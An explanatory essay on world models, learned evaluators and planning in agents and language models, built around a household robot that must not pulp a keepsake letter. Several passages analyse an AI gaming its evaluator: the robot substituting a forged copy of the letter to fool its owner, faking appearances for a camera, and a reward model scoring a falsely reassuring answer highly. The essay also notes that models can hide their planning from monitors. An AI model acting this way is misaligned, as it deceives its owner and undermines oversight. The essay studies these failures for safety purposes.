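*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compares three predictive losses added to MuZero. A reconstruction loss trains MuZero to reconstruct the screen, a contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the true future from unrelated moments, and a self-predictive loss works much like EfficientZero's. The agents trained on 500 levels of each of 16 games and were tested on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain MuZero scored 0.50. It scored 0.57 with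 the reconstruction loss, 0.63 with the contrastive loss and 0.64 with the self-predictive loss. The benefit nearly disappeared when the agents trained on only ten levels.

Reconstruction penalises a missing vase, but usually only in proportion to the number of pixels it occupies. Anand and colleagues therefore added a term for the worst-predicted pixel, so that small objects would count. A model trained on reward alone can lose even information that its reward depends on. In the game Chaser, for example, plain MuZero's predicted states lost the exact position of the player's own character, while the version with reconstruction kept it.

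The same study has a less encouraging result for value learning. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then gave them new tasks with new reward functions. After training on 10 tasks, plain MuZero succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time and the version with reconstruction 25.0 per cent. After 45 tasks, the rates were 17.7 and 18.5 per cent. The better world model made no clear difference when the reward function changed, which is roughly what happens when a value learner learns something new about its owner. But nobody told the agents what the new rewards were, so they may have failed because they didn't know what to aim for, a problem that a planner with a new evaluator would not have.

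More recently, *UniZero* (Pu, Niu et al., 2025) replaced MuZero's dynamics function with a transformer that reads a history of latent states and actions. It learns to predict the next latent state together with reward, value and policy. When a single model had to learn eight Atari games, UniZero's mean human-normalized score was 0.46 and MuZero's was 0.22. The MuZero in this comparison also had a predictive loss, so the gap doesn't measure the value of that loss. In another test, the agent sees a colour, passes through a distracting stage and then has to find the same colour again. UniZero kept succeeding as the delay grew, while MuZero did poorly throughout, and the transformer's memory probably explains much of this difference. A household robot needs this kind of memory to find a letter it has put in a drawer.

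### Dreamer and training in imagination

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, learn a world model and then train a policy on experience that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). To test what shaped the model's representations, its developers blocked the learning signal from reward and value in one test and from reconstruction in another. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so this world model relies much less on reward than MuZero's does.

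Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, presented Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft entirely from recordings. Its training had three stages:

1. A transformer learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers added a policy that imitates the players and a reward predictor that recognises when a task, such as making a pickaxe, is complete.
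3. They froze the transformer and improved the policy in imagined play. The policy chose an action, the transformer predicted the result, the reward predictor scored it, and a value function estimated the reward still to come. Actions that turned out better than the value function had estimated became more likely.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for an agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3. It found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent, but no earlier agent had found any by learning from recordings alone. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find diamonds.

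Two details of the design would be useful in a value learner. The transformer's predictions depend on the agent's actions but cannot depend directly on its current task, so giving the agent the task of finding a diamond doesn't by itself make the model predict one. Half of the training sequences showed players completing a task, and the researchers left these out when training the transformer's predictions, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A household model trained mainly on successful tidying would likewise predict too often that the letter survives.

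Dreamer 4 is still far from modelling people. Minecraft is mostly about blocks and tools, and its real-world test involved a robot moving bowls and towels. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change as the imagined game goes on, which would be a serious fault in a model that has to keep track of one particular letter. But with actions attached to only 100 of its 2,541 hours of recordings, it achieved more than 80 per cent of the accuracy it reached with actions for all of them. Later models could therefore learn mostly from ordinary video, much of which shows people.

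### LeCun's joint-embedding design

In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, proposed a design with a separate world model, cost module and actor. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the world model fills in missing information about the present and predicts the states that imagined actions might lead to. The cost module scores how bad each predicted state is, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

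The cost module combines an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, with a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward. Human values would have to enter through the intrinsic cost, since the critic only forecasts it. This raises the pointing problem again, because the designers must specify the intrinsic cost before training, but it depends on a latent state whose meaning emerges only in training.

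LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns each observation into a latent state, and a predictor $P$ estimates the next one. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a typical loss for a version that includes actions:

$$\left\lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(E)$$

The term $\mathcal{R}$ prevents the encoder from collapsing to a constant. The loss doesn't require the model to produce an image of the scene, so the model can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. It might also ignore something the owner cares about. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, reports a recent proof that one such model recovers the underlying variables of its environment when the dynamics are stationary and the noise is additive. That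 is reassuring, but an environment with a vase that can break and never mend seems to fall outside those conditions.

The best-known planner of this kind is V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their representations. They froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with no rewards or task labels. To plan, the system compares its predicted latent state with the latent state of a photograph of the goal:

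$$\text{cost}(a_{1:T}) = \left\lVert \hat{z}_T - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert_1$$

The planner samples 800 candidate action sequences, keeps the best, samples again near them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot arm then carries out the first action, and the system plans again.

In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. A robot policy trained by imitation succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video. But each task needed three photographs, one of the goal and two of earlier stages, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes results from this family as "promising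 yet still limited".

V-JEPA 2-AC uses photographs of the goal in place of a cost module. This is enough for putting a cup on a plate, but a photograph of a tidy flat can't show whether a letter is inside a closed drawer.

With a trained classifier on top, the V-JEPA 2 encoder can predict what someone in a kitchen will do one second later. The right action was among its first five guesses about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 28 per cent for the best earlier system. Accuracy falls when the model has to predict further ahead. The result shows that the encoder captures people's routines, such as rinsing a sponge and then washing the sink, but not that it represents what the cook wants. The robot planner's own training covered only an arm moving objects on a table.

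### An evaluator for predicted states

In both designs, learned human values would go in the same place. Developers would train an evaluator $V$ that reads a latent state and estimates how good it is by the owner's values, then have the planner maximise

$$J(a_{1:T}) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k}\, V(\hat{s}_{t+k})$$

instead of minimising the distance to a photograph. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes that the reward function is given and mentions in a footnote that designing one is an important engineering problem. For value learning, that footnote contains most of the difficulty.

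A simple evaluator of this kind already works. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which teaches robots new tasks without making them forget old ones, uses a small classifier for each task that takes imagined latent states as input and outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Each classifier is trained on states from demonstrations, with those after completion labeled as successes. In principle, developers could train a similar classifier on states in which the letter is safe or destroyed. *Dream to Remember* also used a second, more general world model but trained no reward model for it, because that world model wasn't accurate enough to improve a policy inside it.

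Dreamer can turn its predictions into video, so an owner could watch a sequence that ends with the letter in the recycling and mark it as bad before the robot did anything. A joint-embedding model would need an extra decoder for this, and the decoder could only show what the encoder had kept.

### How planning exploits the evaluator's mistakes

Millidge argues that a planner in a complex world will need a learned evaluator, because nobody can write one by hand for latent states that don't exist yet. The planner then acts as an adversary to the evaluator. It searches for states with high scores, and a state can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator is wrong about it. It is often easier to find a state that the evaluator wrongly scores highly than to find a good one.

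Suppose the true values of the available plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same spread. On average, half of any plan's score is then error. The evaluator's errors average to zero across all plans, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score grows with the number of plans it compares.

So far, more search helps because the other half of the score reflects real value. Now suppose one plan in 1,000 leads to a blind spot, where the evaluator gives a score of 10 to an outcome worth −5. For example, the robot might put a convincing copy of the letter in the drawer and throw away the original. The middle columns of the table exclude blind spots, and the last two include them.

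| Plans compared | Average score of the chosen plan | Average overestimate | Chance of finding a blind spot | Average true value with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | −5.00 |

The evaluator's blind spots hardly matter when the planner compares ten plans, but when it compares 10,000, it almost always chooses a plan in a blind spot, even though the evaluator is just as accurate. V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 candidates for each action, and its later rounds concentrate on whatever scored well earlier, so it would probably find a blind spot faster than random sampling would. Training a policy in imagination has the same problem, because the policy learns whatever earns imagined reward.

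Errors in the world model can mislead the planner even if the evaluator is perfect. For instance, the model might wrongly predict that the robot can squeeze past the vase. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested published latent world models and found that standard planners do choose plans that exploit the model's errors.

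### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep the planner close to its models' training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unlike the training data. But *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found that limiting actions removes only some of the bad plans. Dreamer 4 instead penalises its policy for diverging from one that imitates human players. This probably rules out many strange plans, but it also discourages good ones that no player has tried. A robot that has just learned about the letter may need such a plan.

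Developers can also train several evaluators and lower a plan's score when the evaluators disagree. This works if the evaluators make different mistakes. If they all learned from examples without forged letters, they may all give the forgery a high score.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while avoiding a relaxed version of exploitation. But a planner with a short horizon would miss delayed harms, such as the letter being pulped days after it goes into the grey box.

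Another approach is to correct the models using the planner's own attempts. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that retrains its world model on the updated policy's behaviour, because a fixed model fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. Millidge likewise sees an advantage in learned evaluators because people can correct them with new examples. But someone has to notice the mistake. An owner fooled by the copy would mark it as a success, and the original may be gone by the time they find out.

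The planner could also search less aggressively. Millidge mentions quantilization, choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of always taking the top one. In the example with 10,000 plans, about ten lead to blind spots, and all ten are in the top 1 per cent. Choosing at random from those 100 plans gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster and an average true value of about 1.2. Choosing from the top 10 per cent gives about the same average with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. These figures don't get worse as the number of plans grows. But the risk applies to every decision, so after 100 decisions at 1 per cent each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent.

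Millidge is fairly optimistic about learned evaluators because they use the same kind of network as world models and so should generalise about as well. Millidge also argues that a planner that optimises too hard against an evaluator should act incoherently rather than pursue a coherent alien goal. The first point is plausible if there are enough good examples of what people value. The second seems weaker, because a planner can pursue a wrong score consistently. If the evaluator scores how the drawer looks to the camera, the robot has a stable reason to fake the right appearance, and a better world model would help it do so.

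## Whether language models can model the world and plan in it

MuZero, Dreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC each have a component designed to predict what happens next. A language model has only a network that outputs one token after another. If it has a world model or a planner, these developed during training, and researchers can't find them just by looking at the model's design.

### A world model inside a policy

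In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without representing it internally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach has a limit. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate world model. An outsider could work out this model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent.

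The theorem applies to a simplified world with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in, the chances of moving between states never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the desk, pulling the drawer and finding it open, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

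The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves some goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth $n$.

The proof extracts the model by using either-or goals. Suppose a drawer sticks and opens on 70 per cent of pulls. An outsider who doesn't know this figure gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and succeed if the drawer then opens at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or press the right button and succeed if the drawer then opens more than $k$ times. The robot cannot change how often the drawer opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely outcome.

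| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The outsider starts at $k = 0$ and raises $k$ until the robot changes buttons. The best possible robot changes at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may press the wrong button when the chances are fairly close. It must still press the right-hand button at 5 and the left-hand one at 8, so it could change at 6, 7 or 8. The outsider repeats this for every state, action and outcome to get a complete transition model.

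For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each pull takes up two sub-goals and the button takes up one, so a goal with ten pulls has depth 21. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. This bound keeps shrinking as the goals get deeper, even if the failure rate is high, as long as that rate stays the same.

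The bound is much weaker for rare events. At $P = 0.001$ and depth 51 it is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. If a tray tips over once in a thousand trips, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that it never tips in the 25 trips that depth 51 allows. The best possible robot therefore always bets on "at most zero times", and so does a robot that believes the tray cannot tip. Their choices would not differ until the goals involved about 693 trips. A robot could perform very well by this standard and still have no model of a rare disaster.

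Richens and colleagues also proved that agents need no such model to be optimal at goals they must reach immediately after their first action. To open the drawer now, a robot needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. It doesn't need to know whether that action works 30 or 90 per cent of the time, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. World models become necessary only for goals with several steps.

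The theorem requires the agent to do fairly well at every goal, which no real agent does. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents that broke this assumption. They trained these agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

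Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse planning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive the world model from a policy and its goals. They avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with inferring values from behaviour alone, because the outsider chooses the goals and assumes that the agent is competent at them. Assuming competence serves much the same purpose as assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them.

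### Random policies and hidden states

Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, and they see only part of any situation. Several 2026 papers extend the theorem towards such agents.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to random policies, provided the failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons gets at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, rising from about 0.105 to 0.19 in the example with 25 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where randomness allows a simpler method that needs less understanding of the problem.

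Cifuentes proved that the result still holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the hidden states and sets no time limit, so an agent can achieve them by moving at random until it has made enough attempts. The agent needs to know about the world only for its first action, when it bets on an outcome. It may also achieve a goal without finding out. Cifuentes notes that the agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals were about what it observes.

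In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtained a more useful result for hidden states. Nayebi also treats each either-or goal as a bet, but requires only that the agent do well on average. In the bet at $k = 6$, the two sides have 65 and 35 per cent chances of success. Always choosing the worse side gives up $(0.65 - 0.35)/0.65$, or 46 per cent, of the best possible success rate. An agent that gives up only 5 per cent on this bet chooses the worse side about 11 per cent of the time. Low average losses therefore limit how often an agent can bet wrongly when the odds are clear.

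The same reasoning applies to memory when part of the world is hidden. Suppose a robot put the letter in the drawer one day and a menu in it another day, and the closed drawer looks the same both days. If the robot can bet well on what it will find, its memory must differ between the two days. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes a related approach to agents that aren't told which world they are in, so anything they know about it must be in their memory of what has happened to them.

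An agent that passes all these tests may still be unable to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. According to Nayebi, its choices reveal how likely each result is after each action, but in general not how the results of two actions are related on a single occasion. If a letter fell behind the desk when the robot moved it, the robot may know how often letters fall when it moves them and when it doesn't, but it can't tell from those frequencies whether this letter would have fallen anyway. A robot that has to work out whether it caused some harm would need more than the theorem guarantees.

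These papers differ on how evenly the knowledge spreads. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it does worse. They conclude that capable agents have accurate models only of parts of the world, and that this is often enough. An agent shopping on a website, for instance, may depend on one step such as logging in. For a single transition that passes their test, the error is at most

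$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With $n = 50$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, this is about 0.043. For the tray that tips over once in a thousand trips, it is about 0.012, which is twelve times the probability itself, so rare events remain a problem. The test also compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs the test must already know that probability.

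### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible harms, the ones that matter most in a home. The proof depends on the agent returning to the same situation and trying again, but a robot that has pulped a letter can't restore it. The robot might still learn about pulping, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

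The theorem also starts from a given list of states. If the list has one state for "paper on the table", an agent can model the states perfectly without distinguishing the letter from a pizza menu. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never require. An agent that achieves thousands of goals about moving, cleaning and fetching things could still lack the concept of a keepsake.

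The theorem is about what happens after an action, not about values, and the agent's goals come from outside. Someone who extracted a complete world model from an agent would know what the agent expects to happen to the letter, but not whether the agent would save it.

Finally, Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the information is present in the policy, and the agent might not use it to plan. A very large table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry doesn't involve comparing possible futures. Their result is still stronger than its best-known predecessor, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, whose slogan is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that, by that theorem's proof, even an agent that always takes the same action would count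 as a model.

### Prediction without the law behind it

Language models acquire whatever world model they have mostly from text. Zhu explains how predicting the next token can teach several skills. Continuing "she dropped the vase on the tiles and it" requires predicting the result of an action, which is the job of a world model. Continuing "the vase was in pieces because she had" requires predicting an action from its result, which is the job of an inverse model. Continuing "she wanted to keep the letter safe, so she" requires predicting what somebody with that goal would do, which is the job of a policy. One network learns all three from the same training loss.

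Good predictions don't prove that a network has learned why things happen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. Kepler described these paths geometrically, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the planets' masses and distances. To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's laws, the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A network that had learned the laws should extrapolate in a way that fits them.

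The transformer predicted paths very accurately but didn't extrapolate as Newton's laws would suggest. The researchers looked for a formula that matched its predictions of force and got a nonsensical one. More data may not have fixed this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem. The transformer only predicted paths and never had to achieve goals. Even an agent that did achieve goals would need only accurate transition probabilities, which it could have without having learned any law that explains them. But knowing the law matters when circumstances change. A network that has learned only what usually happens to paper in a grey box may predict badly when the building gets a new recycling contractor. Networks that did better on the inductive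 bias probe also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

The result is weaker evidence about large language models, because the planet transformer was trained only on planetary paths, while a language model's training data includes many explanations of gravity. A language model can probably state Newton's law and apply it in writing, even if its quick predictions about moving objects rely on something cruder.

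### Plans inside networks

A system without a built-in planner can learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no separate world model and learned from reward alone, but its network processes each position three times before the agent moves.

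Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the agent's activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so most of the information came from the agent's own processing.

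When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one puzzle, the agent first planned a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also change what the agent did by changing the plan in its activations. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

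This is strong evidence that training with reward can produce a planner that nobody designed. But it comes from one small agent in a game played entirely on an eight-by-eight grid, so it does not show how far language models plan.

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that the network represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, usually changing the rest of the line to suit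 it. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this finding into a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word, and that representation both causes it to write the word and shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that testing whether a model's later words can be predicted from its activations is not enough, because a model that always wrote the same word would pass that test.

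The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model must have the noun ready before it can choose the article. The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off the largest model's representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. Amplifying similar representations in models that had chosen the wrong article made the right one much more likely.

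Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound in its activations, it often ended the line with the new sound, so it was preparing the rhyme in advance. But the words it wrote before the rhyme made the new sound no easier to reach than the original line did. The model mostly began the second line without having chosen its last word, and looked back for the rhyme sound near the end. The researchers found rare cases of planning over short phrases, such as preparing "night" before writing "in the night".

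*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activations at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another. This changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the last word of the first line.

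Gemma's result comes from only five pairs of poems, and the plausible range is 48 to 78 per cent. It also concerns only the rhyme, so Gemma may not pass Hanna and Ameisen's test. But the difference between the models is large, and size doesn't explain it, since the 70-billion-parameter model is the largest of the three.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, does little to encourage planning because the model always sees the real previous words. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", and the model can predict the noun from there. A model trained by reinforcement on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. The strongest models of 2026 have had a great deal of it, but none of these studies examined their internal workings.

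### Long tasks

Planning a few words ahead cannot explain how language models complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon on its tests, mostly software tasks, was about an hour, and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Horizons have since grown to many hours.

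Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a robot that handles people's belongings. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 20 hours, for example, would mean a 90 per cent horizon of about three hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 17 minutes. Real failures are probably less regular, but the horizon would still get much shorter as the required reliability rises.

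Under the theorem, competence at goals with many sub-goals requires a world model. Long software tasks also have many sub-goals, but success at them is weaker evidence of a world model because the agent can try again. A single wrong transition can make one of the theorem's goals fail permanently, whereas a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and undo the change. It can find out what an action does by taking it, much as Brooks recommended. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon in software and still predict poorly what will happen to a letter in a grey box. METR's results show that models can keep track of a goal over a very large number of steps, correct their course and combine the results, which would be very hard for a system that only reacted to its latest observation.

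### Written reasoning as search

Much of the planning in these tasks happens in writing. Before a reasoning model answers or acts, it writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. A network does only a limited amount of computation for each token, but writing lets it build on earlier results and keep a record of what it has already considered.

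Suppose a language model controls the robot in the flat and has to decide what to do with a sheet of paper. It might write a proposal to put the sheet in the grey box, where loose paper goes. It might then write a prediction that the neighbour will empty the box on Tuesday and the paper will be pulped. It might evaluate that outcome as bad, because the sheet is worn along a fold and could be a letter somebody keeps, and propose leaving it on the table and asking instead. One network would then have served as the policy, the world model and the evaluator, as Zhu's account of next-token prediction suggests it could.

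Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its plans to the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 learned to notice and correct its own mistakes partway through a problem.

How much this kind of search helps depends on how well the model can check its ideas. Suppose each idea has a 30 per cent chance of being good. A model that takes its first idea succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If it can consider up to five independent ideas and always recognises whether one is good, it succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If it also accepts one in five bad ideas, its success rate falls to 64 per cent. Considering more ideas can't raise that above 68 per cent, because the model sometimes accepts a bad idea before it reaches a good one. In programming, a test can check each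 idea, but for the letter the model has to rely on its own predictions and its own view of what the owner cares about.

MuZero's tree search is much more orderly than written reasoning. It keeps a separate latent state for every imagined position, and a formula brings it back to neglected actions. Written reasoning is a single sequence of text. A state is whatever the model has written about the situation, together with whatever its activations represent. No formula returns the model to a neglected option, and a rejected idea stays in the text, where it can still influence what comes next. The model also produces its final action by the same next-token prediction as everything else, so it can write the conclusion that it should leave the letter alone and then put the letter in the box.

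But written reasoning can do things that MuZero cannot. A sentence such as "the box goes out on Tuesday" covers several days at once, while MuZero predicts one move at a time and becomes less accurate with each move. A language model can also propose actions such as asking the owner or photographing the letter, rather than choosing from a fixed list as MuZero does. And if the owner mentions that the letter was from their father, the language model can use this in its next evaluation, without the new reward and further training that MuZero would need.

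People can also read written reasoning, which makes it easier to check than the plans in a Sokoban agent's activations. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have read what models wrote and caught them pursuing hidden goals. A model that could plan at length without writing would be harder to monitor. Hanna and Ameisen found little such planning in Qwen-3, but it increased with model size.

The written search covers only the consequences the model generates. A robot may answer correctly, if asked, that the neighbour empties the grey box on Tuesdays. But if nothing in the situation prompts it to consider the neighbour while it is deciding, it will judge the plan by whether the floor ends up tidy.

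## How training makes a language model act on human values

After only predictive training, a language model can explain why someone would treasure a father's letter, and can just as fluently continue a story in which a careless nephew throws the letter out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare such a model to an author who has to understand every character in the book. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has him write a lukewarm reference. Predictive training rewards likely continuations, and producing them requires an understanding of loyalty but not a preference for loyal people over disloyal ones.

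Post-training has to make the model act on this knowledge, and another of their experiments shows part of how that happens. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decided which of two tasks the model would get, and cut the message off just before the result. The finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred one task and strongly avoided the other. It tended to predict the result that led to the preferred task, in one version giving that result a probability of 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The base model usually gave the two results about even odds. Post-training concentrates on the assistant's side of a conversation, and the toss was on the user's side, so the preference had spread beyond the answers that developers trained.

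Developers usually begin post-training with imitative learning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. After that, the model's behavior depends a great deal on what the developers reward.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. The usual rule for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

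$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the formula for noisily rational choice from inverse planning, with two options and $\beta = 1$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the option the person chose.

Suppose a user clearing out a late parent's desk asks whether to recycle an old letter. Answer A suggests asking the family first, and answer B says to recycle it. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, so it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The rater does prefer A, so the loss is 0.37. Training then moves the scores apart, perhaps to 1.5 and 0.1, which raises the predicted probability to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.22. If the rater had preferred B, the initial loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores in the opposite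 direction more than twice as strongly.

An answer earns a high score by winning comparisons, and it can win for reasons that have little to do with what the user values. Raters see the answer but not its consequences. If 60 per cent of them prefer an answer because it sounds confident, the reward model will learn to score it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the alternative, whether or not it is true. Pooling raters also hides the differences between them. If 70 per cent would rather have a clear desk than a keepsake, the model will score recycling the keepsake 0.85 higher than keeping it for every user, including those who would rather keep it.

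### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is a learned evaluator, so strong optimisation finds its mistakes, much as a planner does. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty when the model drifts from the one they started with, which has had predictive training and usually some imitative learning. Training maximises the average of

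$$r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, $\pi$ gives the current model's, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy by this standard is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The table adds a third answer, C, which falsely assures the user that the letter is a worthless photocopy. The reward model fails to detect the falsehood and gives C a score of 4. All the starting figures are invented.

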